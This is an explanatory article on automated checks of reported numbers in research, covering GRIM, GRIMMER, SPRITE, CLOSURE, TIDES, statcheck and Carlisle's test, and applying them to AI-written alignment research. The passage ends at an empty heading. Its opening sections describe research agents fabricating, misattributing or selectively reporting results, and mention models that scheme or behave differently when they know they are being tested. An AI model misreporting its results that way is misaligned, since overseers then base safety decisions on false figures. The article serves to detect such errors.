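# Automated integrity checks for AI-written alignment research

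## What is an integrity check, and why does AI-written alignment research need one?

An integrity check tests whether a reported result is what the work produced. Scientists developed the older checks for papers by human authors, to see whether the printed averages, percentages and test statistics could all be true at once. AI systems now also run experiments and write papers, and newer checks use the files these systems leave behind. Neither kind of check tests the design of an experiment, so a badly designed one will pass if its author reports it accurately.

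In an invented example, an AI system tests a language model for honesty and reports in a paper that the model deceived its user on 41.6% of 150 test prompts. A reader at the company that built the model wonders whether to believe this result. Nobody at the company watched the experiment, and the AI system that ran it also wrote the code, graded the answers and drafted the paper.

The system in this story is a research agent, an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs code, and reports the results with little human help. It does alignment research, the study of whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend and how to make them do so. Figures like 41.6% matter because people combine many such results into a safety assessment, an overall judgement of how likely a model is to be dangerous. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026)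 sketches a programme in which agents and human researchers together estimate the probability that the next model is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the model, and it then helps assess its own successor. A wrong number in one paper can therefore affect decisions well beyond that paper, and an over-optimistic assessment can put a dangerous model into use before anyone finds the mistake.

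### Three questions about one number

A reader who doubts the 41.6% has three separate questions: whether the number is possible, whether this run produced it, and whether it supports the paper's claim.

Arithmetic can show whether a reported percentage is possible. A test with 150 prompts can produce from 0 to 150 deceptive answers, so only 151 percentages are possible. Anyone with a calculator can check whether 41.6% is one of them after rounding.

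Fabrication means reporting a result that the described work did not produce. For example, an agent's code might crash after 30 prompts, and the agent might fill in a plausible percentage. Researchers define fabrication differently, so a fabrication rate means little without the definition used.

Misattribution is harder to spot, because the number is real. The agent takes it from its own files and reports it as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. For example, 41.6% might have been the deception rate of an earlier version of the model, or the share of answers the grader marked as evasive. A reader who searched the files for "41.6" would find it and be more likely to believe the claim.

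Selective reporting means running many analyses and reporting only the favourable ones without saying so. Suppose the model deceives its user 35% of the time, and the agent repeats the test on 20 fresh sets of 150 prompts. Chance alone typically shifts each result by about four percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will average about 42%. If the agent reports only that result, the reader sees a rate about seven points too high, even though the code worked and one of the runs did produce that figure.

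A number can also pass all these checks and still not show what the paper says it shows. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py". The model under test can see the name and learn that it is being tested, a slip they think a human researcher would be unlikely to make. If this happened in the invented case, the 41.6% could be possible, correctly copied and from the only analysis the agent ran, but it would describe how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested, which may differ from how it behaves with a customer. The figure would also be misleading if the grader counted honest mistakes as lies.

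Strictly speaking, an integrity check does not cover this last question, which is about what a result means. Bowkis and colleagues count such judgements among what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They think alignment research contains many of them. Developers cannot safely put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so researchers measure stand-ins, such as honesty tests, and then argue about how much they can infer from the results.

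### What a checker has to work with

How far a checker can get with these questions depends on the evidence to hand, and there are four kinds.

When only the paper is available, it can still be put through a printed-number check, which uses only what the paper prints, such as percentages, sample sizes, and tables whose rows should add up. This check takes little effort and doesn't need the author's cooperation. It can show that a figure such as 41.6% is impossible for the stated sample size, or that it contradicts a figure three pages later, but not that anybody ran the experiment, because invented numbers can also be consistent. A language-model reviewer, meaning a language model asked to judge a paper, usually has the same limit because it also works from the text alone.

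A checker may also have the paper's artifacts and trace. The artifacts are the files behind the paper, including code, data, result files and logs. The trace is the step-by-step record of what the research agent did during the project, including the commands it ran, the errors it met and the runs it abandoned. With these, the checker can open the results file, count the answers that the grader marked as deceptive, and divide by the number of prompts. The aim is to establish the number's provenance, which is the record of the run and computation that produced it. Human teams often work partly on paper, in spreadsheets and in conversation. A research agent does nearly everything through a computer, so a laboratory that logs the agent's work can keep a far more complete record than most human projects do.

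Rerunning the code shows whether the program in the folder produces the number in the paper. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a rerun of the honesty test might give 39% or 44%, and the checker has to decide how large a difference to attribute to chance. A rerun also repeats any mistakes in the code, so if the grader mislabels honest errors as deception, it will do so again.

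The most demanding evidence is a new experiment, with new prompts and code and perhaps a different grader. It bears most directly on the reader's question of whether this model deceives people. It is also the slowest and most expensive of the four, and it goes beyond an integrity check, because a new experiment can come out at 20% even if nobody misreported the old one.

### The aims of forensic metascience

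Forensic metascience is the practice of testing, from the paper alone, whether a scientific paper's numbers, images and text are consistent with each other. *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* (Heathers, 2025), a short free book by the data analyst James Heathers, collects methods for doing this, along with code for applying them. Heathers writes that the analysis is "designed to modify trust" by evaluating consistency, not to "find fraud". It does sometimes find fraud, which he calls the "loudest consequence" of the work. In announcing the book, Heathers (2025) included research integrity officers, ethics committees, journalists and people doing due diligence among its intended readers. Many of them need to know how far to rely on a paper well before they need to know anyone's motives.

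The techniques range from simple ones, such as checking whether percentages add up to 100, to tests that work out which averages are possible for a given sample size. In *Book Review*, Motulsky, the founder of a statistics software company, stresses the book's warning that an inconsistency does not by itself prove misconduct. In the invented case, suppose the agent threw out 25 faulty prompts and forgot to change the sample size in the text. It could then have counted 52 deceptive answers among 125, which is exactly 41.6%. The printed sentence would be false even though the experiment was sound. A checker who noticed the mismatch would have good reason to trust the sentence less until someone had looked at the files, but no reason yet to suspect fabrication.

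This modest aim suits AI authors well. The reader at the company has to decide how much to rely on the 41.6% figure, and can do so without settling the contested question of whether a research agent can intend to mislead.

### How much research AI does in late 2026

The case for automating such checks rests largely on the volume of AI-written research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) presents measurements of the company's own research staff. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the gain may come from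 a better choice of tasks. The agents' skill is also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents still failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

AI agents do a large amount of work at OpenAI. The Rundown AI reports that in October they averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day for each OpenAI researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 6 September, reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. In that report, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in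 the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a similar shift on a different scale. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, track among other things how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that Claude led about 26% of that work in August, up from under 1% in February, and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. The ratings came partly from Claude itself, which is a reason to treat the exact percentage with some care.

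The amount of work AI agents do is an imperfect guide to how many results need checking. On the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that in OpenAI's November charts, the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off while token use, roughly the amount of text the agents process, kept climbing steeply. Agents also do best where success is easy to verify. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in August, describes a trial in which frontier agents received the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and thousands of dollars' worth of computing credits. It concludes that agents can't yet do this kind of open-ended research.

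AI agents are already doing alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents devise training methods against deception and nine other faults, and the agents produced "far more methods than a human could inspect by rerunning them". An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers paid human experts $150 an hour for ideas. At those prices, an hour of expert checking costs about as much as 37 hours of agent work.

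If it takes ten minutes to trace one number in a paper back to its source by hand, a paper with 60 numbers takes ten hours, longer than many of the tasks that agents now finish alone. Laboratories already strictly limit human review when they monitor agents for dangerous behaviour. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that human reviewers see only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged.

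Checking AI-written research is already a burden in mathematics. OpenAI released a batch of AI-produced results on 6 October. By the next day, according to The Rundown AI, it had withdrawn three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others the same day. Many of the proofs in that batch came with formal versions, which a computer can verify line by line. No program can do the same for a claim in alignment research, such as that a model deceived its user on 41.6% of prompts.

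### Scoring the checks themselves

An automated check can examine every number in every paper and give people a short list of possible errors to review. Three quantities help describe how good that list is. The base rate is the share of results that contain errors before any check is run. Recall is the share of the cases a check looks for that it finds. Precision is the share of the cases it flags that are flagged correctly.

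Suppose 50 of 1,000 reported results are wrong, a base rate of 5%. A check flags 80 results, of which 40 are wrong. Its recall is 80%, because it catches 40 of the 50 errors and misses ten. Its precision is 40 out of 80, or 50%, so someone would investigate a sound result for half the flags.

The same check has lower precision on a more careful set of papers, with only ten wrong results in 1,000. It still finds 80% of the errors, which is eight, and still raises a false alarm on about 4% of the 990 sound results, which is about 42. Precision falls from 50% to 16%. A check's precision on one body of research is therefore not a reliable guide to its precision on another, especially when going from human papers to AI-written ones, where errors may be more or less common and of a different kind.

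## How can printed numbers show that a result is impossible?

The 41.6% in the invented paper is impossible for 150 prompts, because 62 deceptive answers would be 41.3% and 63 would be 42.0%. Most checks on printed numbers extend this arithmetic. Researchers built many of them for questionnaire studies in psychology, where people answer on a scale of, say, 1 to 7. These studies report how many people answered, their mean answer, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. The three numbers constrain one another, so inventing or miscopying one often produces a combination that no real answers could give.

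### GRIM: which means are possible

Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which checks whether a printed mean is possible for its sample size. Suppose 28 people answer a question on a 1–7 scale and a paper gives their mean as 5.19. Every answer is a whole number, so the total must be too. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, and the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146. But 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so the printed mean is impossible.

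Software runs the same check on a range, to allow for rounding. A printed 5.19 could be any value from 5.185 up to, but not including, 5.195. Multiplying both ends by 28 gives a total between 145.18 and 145.46. No whole number lies in that range, so the mean fails the check.

GRIM's chance of catching a wrong mean depends on the sample size, N. Two decimal places allow 100 endings, from .00 to .99. The total moves in steps of one, so the mean moves in steps of 1/N, and a sample smaller than 100 can produce only N of those endings. A wrong mean with a random ending therefore fails the test with a probability of about 1 − N/100, which is 72% for 28 people and 30% for 70. The probability is zero for 100 or more people, because every two-decimal mean is then possible. *GRIM*, the guide to the test in the free software package scrutiny, gives the general formula as 1 − NL/10^D, or zero if that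 is negative, where D is the number of decimal places and L is the number of questions that go into each person's score.

The test works better on percentages than it might seem to, because 41.6% is the proportion 0.416, which has three decimal places. With 150 prompts, only 150 of the 1,000 possible three-digit endings can occur, so a random error has an 85% chance of failing the test. An error that isn't random can still pass. If the agent had copied 41.3% from another run of 150 prompts, for example, the number would pass because 150 real answers produced it.

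GRIM needs only a mean and a sample size, and most false alarms come from misunderstanding one of the two. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) lists what a checker must establish first: that the scores are whole numbers, that the mean is a plain average of them, and what the sample size, number of decimal places and rounding rule are. Age often causes mistakes. People usually give it in whole years, but a researcher may calculate fractional ages from dates of birth, in which case a mean age that fails GRIM isn't evidence of an error.

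Averaged scores led to a published dispute over GRIM-style checks. Wisman and Shrira had reported experiments suggesting that men respond to the smell of women's sexual arousal. Sakaluk applied the checks, treating each man's attractiveness score as one whole-number rating, and found several means impossible. Wisman and Shrira replied that each score combined two or three ratings of the same smell. The right divisor was therefore 2N or 3N, which made some of the flagged means possible.

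The check can also mislead when the group sizes are uncertain, since people skip questions and papers sometimes print only a total. One example in scrutiny, taken from Bauer and Francis, is a study of 40 people that reported group means of 5.3 and 4.71. With 20 people in each group, 4.71 is impossible. With 17 people in the group that averaged 4.71 and 23 in the other, both means are possible. Leaving off a final zero can also change the result. For 16 people, a mean of 3.4 is possible if it was rounded to one decimal place (54/16 is 3.375), but if the author meant 3.40, no total fits.

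In the closest cases, the result depends on the rounding rule. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* describes a trial of relaxation for cancer patients, with 40 people in each group and a score that counted answers to eight two-option questions. One printed mean was 5.67. A total of 227 gives exactly 5.675, which ordinarily rounds to 5.68, so 5.67 fails. By default, scrutiny accepts a final 5 rounded in either direction, so 5.67 passes. For a sample of 40, accepting both directions lowers the share of random errors that fail from 60% to 40%.

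If the assumptions hold, a failed check means the printed sentence contains an error, though it may be only a typo or an outdated sample size.

### GRIMMER: which standard deviations are possible

Jordan Anaya extended the idea to SDs with the GRIMMER test (granularity-related inconsistency of means mapped to error repeats). Anaya simulated a huge number of samples and found regular patterns in the SDs they could produce. Allard (2018) reached the same result with a few lines of algebra in *Analytic-GRIMMER*, and scrutiny uses that version.

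The usual formula for the SD rearranges to

sum of squared answers = (N − 1) × SD² + N × mean².

When every answer is a whole number, the sum of the squared answers must also be whole. That sum equals (n − 1) × SD² + n × mean², where n is the number of answers. For example, a paper might report a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 1.20 for ten people. The mean passes GRIM because ten whole numbers can total 35. The SD is rounded, so the unrounded value lies between 1.195 and 1.205, which puts the sum of squares between 135.35 and 135.57. No whole number falls in that range, so the reported SD is impossible.

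Allard's version also checks whether the sum of the squares is odd or even. An odd number squared is odd and an even number squared is even, so the sum of the squares must be odd whenever the sum of the answers is odd. Had the paper printed an SD of 1.22, the sum of the squares would have to lie between 135.79 and 136.01, and the only whole number in that range is 136. But the answers add up to 35, which is odd, so the sum of their squares can't be 136, and an SD of 1.22 is impossible too. For ten people with a mean of 3.50, the next possible SD after 1.18 is 1.27.

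To see how much this adds, Allard ran the test on about 11 million combinations of mean, SD and sample size, for samples of 5 to 50 people. GRIM alone ruled out 76% of them. The new steps ruled out another 12%, half of those GRIM had passed. The test also passed the means and SDs of all 100,000 genuine samples that Allard generated.

An honestly reported SD can fail GRIMMER if it was calculated with a different formula. The usual formula for a sample divides by N − 1, but some software, including the popular Python library NumPy, divides by N by default. In the example above, dividing by N makes an SD of 1.20 possible, with a sum of squares of 137. GRIMMER also relies on GRIM's assumptions and becomes less able to detect errors as samples grow. The checking software can be wrong too. One version of scrutiny's *GRIMMER* guide told users to avoid the setting for scores built from several questions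 because that setting had a bug.

GRIMMER also ignores where the scale ends. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) points out that GRIMMER treats negative answers as possible, so an SD that no real questionnaire could produce may still pass.

### Rebuilding the data behind a summary

Another approach, SPRITE (sample parameter reconstruction via iterative techniques), searches for a set of answers that would give the printed numbers. As *Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) describes it, the user supplies the mean, SD, sample size and range of the scale. The program builds a starting sample with the right mean, then adjusts its values until the SD is right too.

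For example, a paper might report a mean of 3.50 and an SD of 1.27 for ten people's answers on a 1–5 scale. Five 3s and five 4s have the right mean, but their SD is only 0.53. Lowering one answer by a point and raising another by a point keeps the total at 35 but can change the SD. Changing a 3 to a 2 and a 4 to a 5 raises the SD to 0.85. Doing this a second time raises it to 1.08, and a third time to 1.27. The program has then found a sample that matches both reported numbers: three 2s, two 3s, two 4s and three 5s.

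The sample SPRITE finds may not be the one the researchers collected, because others can fit equally well. A user therefore runs SPRITE many times and looks at what the samples have in common. Crone and Green give the example of 1,000 people rating their hopes for the future on a 1–7 scale. If every reconstruction used only two of the seven answers, the summary would be hard to believe, though not impossible. SPRITE searches by trial, so its failure to find a sample does not prove that none exists.

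CLOSURE (complete listing of original samples of underlying raw evidence) removes that doubt by finding every sample that fits. For the ten answers above, exactly three samples fit, ignoring the order of the answers.

| Number of people answering | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Sample B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Sample C | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

In all of these possible datasets, at least two people answered 5. A claim in the paper that nobody chose the top of the scale would therefore contradict the printed mean and SD.

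Larger samples give longer lists of possible datasets. The documentation of *unsum*, the software package that runs CLOSURE, gives an example with 130 people, a 1–5 scale, a mean of 2.7 and an SD of 1.9. 5,359 samples fit these ordinary-looking numbers, and even in the ones with the least spread, about 109 of the 130 people chose either 1 or 5. That might be believable for a question that splits people into two camps, but if the question were how tired they felt after lunch, a reader would want to see the data.

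If the list is empty, the printed numbers cannot all be right. Producing a full list can take a long time when the sample is large and the answers are widely spread. *Reconstruct Raw Data from Summary Statistics* (Jung, 2026) explains that the program can stop at the first sample it finds if the user only needs to know whether one exists. Jung also warns that the program does not yet apply every rounding rule strictly. It includes both ends of each rounding range, so it would pass borderline cases such as the relaxation trial's 5.67.

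SPRITE and CLOSURE both need the correct ends of the scale. If the researchers scored answers from 0 to 6 and the checker enters 1 to 7, a correct summary may appear to have no solution. A mislabelled column can have the same effect. For example, if a table labels the standard error as the SD, the answers will seem to vary much less than they did, because the standard error is the SD divided by the square root of N.

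TIDES (truncation-induced dependency in summary statistics) uses the ends of the scale more directly. On a 1–7 scale, 20 people with a mean of 4.00 can have an SD as high as 3.08, if half answer 1 and half answer 7. With a mean of 6.40, the SD can be no higher than 1.85, which occurs if eighteen people answer 7 and two answer 1. A printed SD of 2.11 beside that mean would be impossible, even though it would pass both GRIM and GRIMMER.

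In general, the SD can be no larger than the square root of (mean − lowest) × (highest − mean) × N/(N − 1). This ceiling also holds for scores that are not whole numbers and for samples far too large for GRIM. In *An overview of tools for detecting irregularities in reported summary statistics*, Jung, Hussey and Elson describe TIDES, which they are still developing, as a way to judge an SD's size in the context of the other statistics. An SD just under the ceiling is possible only if nearly everyone answered at one extreme or the other, and the checker has to know what people were rating to judge whether that is odd. A wrong scale or a column of mislabelled SDs will also make TIDES results misleading.

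### statcheck: does the p-value follow from the test?

Many papers test whether a difference between groups could be due to chance and print the result in a form such as t(28) = 2.20, p = .036. The t statistic compares the size of the difference with the noise in the data. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the number of people. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and by convention researchers call a result significant when p is below .05. Any two of t, the degrees of freedom and p determine the third.

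The program statcheck looks for mistakes in printed p-values. *Verifying the accuracy of statistical significance testing in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews* compares it to a spellchecker. Statcheck converts a paper to plain text, searches for results in American Psychological Association style, recalculates each p-value and compares it with the printed one. It handles common tests, including t, F, chi-square and z tests and correlations. If a paper gives "p < .05" instead of an exact value, statcheck adjusts the comparison.

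For t(28) = 2.20, the recalculated p is about .036. The printed t could have been anything from 2.195 to 2.205 before rounding, which puts p between .036 and .037. A paper that printed p = .03 would contain an inconsistency, but the result would be significant either way. Printing p = .06 would be more serious, because the recalculated value falls on the other side of .05. *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy* calls this a gross inconsistency. The term describes the effect of the error, not its cause, which could be as simple as dropping a zero and typing p = .36.

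Statcheck flags some correct results as errors. A researcher who predicted the direction of a difference may run a one-sided test, which for t(28) = 2.20 halves the p-value from .036 to .018. Statcheck accepts a p-value that is correct for a one-sided test if "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional" appears anywhere in the paper, but an author may have used such a test without saying so. A researcher who ran three tests may also multiply each p-value by three to correct for the extra chances of a fluke, and print t(28) = 2.20, p = .11. The correction is legitimate, but the printed p-value no longer matches the t-value and degrees of freedom.

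Statcheck does not read results in tables or in styles other than APA. It also cannot detect an invented t value reported with the correct p value, which anyone can calculate with a statistics program in a few seconds.

### Carlisle's test: improbable, not impossible

The anaesthetist John Carlisle developed a test that checks the baseline table in reports of clinical trials. This table usually comes first and compares the treatment and control groups before treatment, by age, weight, blood pressure and so on. Trials assign people to these groups at random, so any difference in the table should be due to chance. Groups that differ far too much suggest that the assignment was not random, and groups that hardly differ at all suggest that somebody may have made up the figures without knowing how much real groups vary.

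*On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* (2022) describes the procedure in two steps. The checker computes a p-value for each continuous variable in the table, for example with a t-test on the printed means, SDs and group sizes, and then combines these into a single p-value. If the groups were really assigned at random, each variable's p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Groups that are nearly identical give p-values close to 1.

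Suppose a table compares groups on five variables and reports p-values of .95, .93, .97, .91 and .96. None would be strange alone. Stouffer's method is a standard way to combine them. It converts each p-value into a score on the bell curve, adds the scores and divides the sum by the square root of five. The result is 3.62, and groups at least this similar would arise by chance in about one in 7,000 trials.

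Unlike a mean of 5.19 from 28 whole numbers, which GRIM shows to be impossible, a one-in-7,000 table will occur by chance if people run enough honest trials. Carlisle applied the test to 5,087 trials in a 2017 paper. If all of them were honest, the chance of at least one table this improbable would be slightly better than even. The paper's title, which begins *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling*, allows for causes other than fabrication.

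The "one in 7,000" also depends on assumptions about how the data arose, whereas GRIM requires only knowledge of what people counted. Stouffer's method treats the five variables as independent. In a real trial, heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure, so two groups that happen to match on weight will tend to match on blood pressure too, and the checker will count one coincidence twice. If every pair of the five scores had a correlation of 0.5, the same table would turn up about once in 55 trials. Printed tables seldom show these correlations, so the checker often cannot correct for them.

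A table can also look improbable for other innocent reasons. Some trials balance the groups by age or sex as people join, which makes the groups more alike than chance would. Rounding can hide differences between groups. Mean ages of 53.8 and 54.2 both become 54, and a t-test on two identical means gives a p-value of exactly 1. The t-test also assumes that the group means would roughly follow a bell curve, which can be false in a small trial when a few patients have extreme values.

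Carlisle applied the method only to continuous measurements. Others have used it on yes-or-no variables such as smoking, which *On the incorrect use of Carlisle's method for dichotomous variables* criticises. For example, if two groups of 20 people include two smokers between them, either each group has one smoker or one group has both. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for such counts, gives a p-value of 1 for the even split and .49 for the other, and no other value is possible. The even split occurs 51% of the time, so a method that treats values near 1 as rare will flag an ordinary outcome as suspicious.

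Other tests look for different unlikely patterns. Crone and Green describe one by Uri Simonsohn that simulates many studies to see how often the SDs of separate groups would be as similar as the printed ones. Another uses Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many natural collections begin with the digit 1. It needs raw data that ideally range from 1 to 100,000, with at least 250 observations, which psychologists seldom have. Crone and Green also note that many of these methods began with suspicions about a particular researcher. This is a reason to be cautious about the probabilities, because a paper has many features that could look odd, and the chance that at least one does is much higher than the chance that the specific feature someone noticed would.

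### Images and text

*Forensic methodology* describes the work of people such as Elisabeth Bik, who inspects published images by eye for signs of duplication or manipulation. It also reports that publishers now combine image, text and statistical checks on shared screening platforms. A duplicated image is more like an improbable table than an impossible mean, because a checker has to judge whether two pictures are too alike to have separate origins. Even if they are, an author may have inserted the wrong file by mistake.

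## What have these checks found in human research, and how often do they mislead?

Printed-number checks have found errors in about half of the psychology papers they could test. Most of the errors are small, and readers can seldom tell from the paper alone how they arose. The evidence from clinical trials is more worrying. An editor who obtained the patient records for submitted trials found false data far more often than was apparent from the printed summaries. The checks also raise false alarms, and the rate depends heavily on what counts as an error.

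### Surveys of psychology papers

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals. The program could check 258,105 p-values in 16,695 of them. In 49.6% of those 16,695 articles, at least one p-value did not match its test statistic and degrees of freedom. In 12.9%, at least one mismatch was a gross inconsistency, meaning that the reported and recalculated p-values fell on opposite sides of .05.

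The error rate is lower when counted per p-value: 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so. More articles than that were affected because a typical article had 11 results, any of which could be wrong. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the highest share of articles with an inconsistency, 57.6%, because it reported more p-values per article, though each was less likely to be inconsistent than in most of the other journals. A research agent's report with 200 numbers would also look bad if judged by whether it contained any error, even if few of its numbers were wrong.

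The errors tended to favour the authors, with gross inconsistencies in 1.56% of the p-values reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as non-significant. Some authors may round p-values down on purpose, as about a fifth of psychologists admitted doing in an earlier survey. Authors may also check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. Or errors may be equally common in both directions, with journals more willing to publish those that make a result look significant. Nuijten and colleagues could not determine from the printed numbers which of these explanations was right. Some of the mismatches are probably slips, such as typing an F of 1.203 instead of 12.03.

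Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced GRIM and tried it on 260 recent psychology articles. Only 71 contained means that it could check. Of these, 36 had at least one apparently impossible mean and 16 had several. Brown and Heathers asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. But Pleunes (2025) recounts in *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* that one dataset also showed that Brown and Heathers had mistaken a score built from several questions for a single answer, so some of the means they had thought impossible were possible.

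### Clinical trials, with and without the patient records

Carlisle's 2017 study of baseline tables in 5,087 published trials found extreme p-values in more than 80 of them (under 2%), according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Carlisle was an editor at the journal *Anaesthesia* and could ask for more than the published tables.

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes checks on all 526 trials submitted to the journal over about three years. Carlisle obtained a spreadsheet of each patient's measurements for 153 trials and found false data in 67 of them (44%), but in only 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2%). "False" covered duplicated tables and figures, repeated blocks of data, impossible values and wrong calculations. Carlisle classed 40 of the 153 as "zombie" trials, with flaws serious enough to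 warrant retraction if the trial had been published, compared with 3 of the 373. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2026 review, describes those 40 as trials with fabricated data, but Carlisle's category also covers incompetence.

The two groups differed from the start. At first, Carlisle requested spreadsheets only for trials that had raised suspicion. From early 2019, the journal requested them routinely from authors in the seven countries that submitted the most papers. The 44% therefore does not estimate the rate for trials in general. But the selection of suspicious trials cannot explain all of it, because 59 of 137 spreadsheets (43%) still contained false data after the routine requests began. The classification also relied on the judgement of one person, who knew the authors' history.

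Some of the faults could not be detected from means or SDs. In one spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns, copied blocks became visible only when Carlisle sorted the patients by age, height and weight. In another trial, Carlisle did not notice repeated sequences until the paper's fourth revision. The trial's authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data.

Carlisle's own baseline test was a poor substitute for the records. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had an unremarkable baseline table, with a combined p-value above .01. A journal that requested records only when the p-value fell below that threshold would have caught 12 of the 73, a recall of 16%. Precision was higher, as Carlisle identified false data in about half of the 25 trials below the threshold.

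The printed numbers were sometimes enough. In one trial without a spreadsheet, all 32 reported rates had even counts, such as 26 and 66 patients out of 100. If odd and even counts were equally likely, this would happen about once in four billion papers. Carlisle's own paper contains an ordinary slip, giving the number of trials with false data as 73 in most places and 74 in one.

Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, applied Carlisle's test to 568 trials from across medicine. By chance, 5% of trials should have groups that look too similar and 5% groups that look too different. They found 7.9% and 18.3%, or 26.2% together. Klang and Olsson take this as a sign of problems with randomisation, but their further analyses show that it could also have innocent causes. Allowing for authors who had confused standard errors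 with SDs reduced the total to 20.6%. Assuming instead that the measurements within each trial had a correlation of 0.4 reduced it to 17.1%, and a correlation of 0.8 reduced it to 9.2%, slightly below the 10% expected by chance.

A correlation of 0.8 between every pair of measurements is implausibly high, so some of the excess is probably real. The most extreme trials are the hardest to explain. Groups as different as theirs should occur in 0.1% of trials, but they occurred in 9.3%. Assuming a correlation of 0.8 lowers that figure only to 2.5%.

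### How accurate is statcheck?

Statcheck's developers tested it on 1,120 results from 48 articles that people had already checked by hand (*The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies*, 2017). Nuijten summarised its accuracy as 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings and on what counted as an error (*statcheck a spellchecker for statistics*, 2018).

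That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because accuracy also counts every correct result that the program doesn't flag. Only 34 of the 685 results that statcheck extracted were wrong by the ordinary standard, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored 95%. The study's counts, which Pleunes reprints, also give the precision of the flags.

| What counts as an error | Correct flags, default setting | Correct flags, allowing for one-sided tests |
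|---|---|---|
| Any inconsistency | 34 of 60 (57%) | 29 of 48 (60%) |
| Any inconsistency, stricter definition | 52 of 60 (87%) | 47 of 48 (98%) |
| Gross inconsistency | 8 of 14 (57%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |

The stricter definition counts 18 more results as errors. Seven of them were reported as "p = .000", although a p-value cannot be exactly zero. In the other 11, the authors had corrected the p-value but printed the uncorrected degrees of freedom. Both are reporting faults, but few readers would change their minds about a study because of them. Allowing for one-sided tests removed all six false alarms about gross inconsistencies, but it also caused one real gross inconsistency to be missed. With so few gross inconsistencies in the sample, the 100% is only a rough estimate.

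Pleunes recalculated these percentages and found one that did not fit. The validation study had printed five false alarms where the correct number was one, and its authors have since corrected the table.

The psychologist Thomas Schmidt objected in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016) that the program flags properly corrected p-values as errors. In the original survey, Nuijten and colleagues searched for "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction, found it in only 96 of 30,717 articles, and concluded that corrections were too rare to matter. The validation study found that corrections were more common than this but did not explain the high error rates. In a sample of articles chosen to examine corrections, 97 of 798 inconsistencies (12%) were associated with one. The share was a third for the Greenhouse–Geisser correction, which researchers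 use when they measure the same people repeatedly, so a flag on that kind of result deserves more doubt.

Statcheck also misses many results altogether, extracting only 61% of those in the validation set. The recall of 85% to 100% that its developers reported covers only the results it extracted. If errors are equally common in the results it missed, the program finds at most about six in ten of the errors in a paper. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, cites an even lower figure, 52%, from Schmidt's reanalysis of the validation data.

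Böschen, who wrote a competing extraction program, ran statcheck on 187 short, invented test strings. It skipped results that had a semicolon in place of a comma or a second space after the comma. It also misread R², a measure of how well a model fits, as a chi-square statistic and then reported an error. Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck to look for irregularities. The strings cannot show how often such formats occur in real papers, so they do not support a verdict that broad. But they do show that statcheck leaves any result it cannot parse out of its report, which is a serious weakness in a spellchecker. An author whose typing error breaks the expected format gets no warning and may assume the result passed.

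### Can a language model find the numbers?

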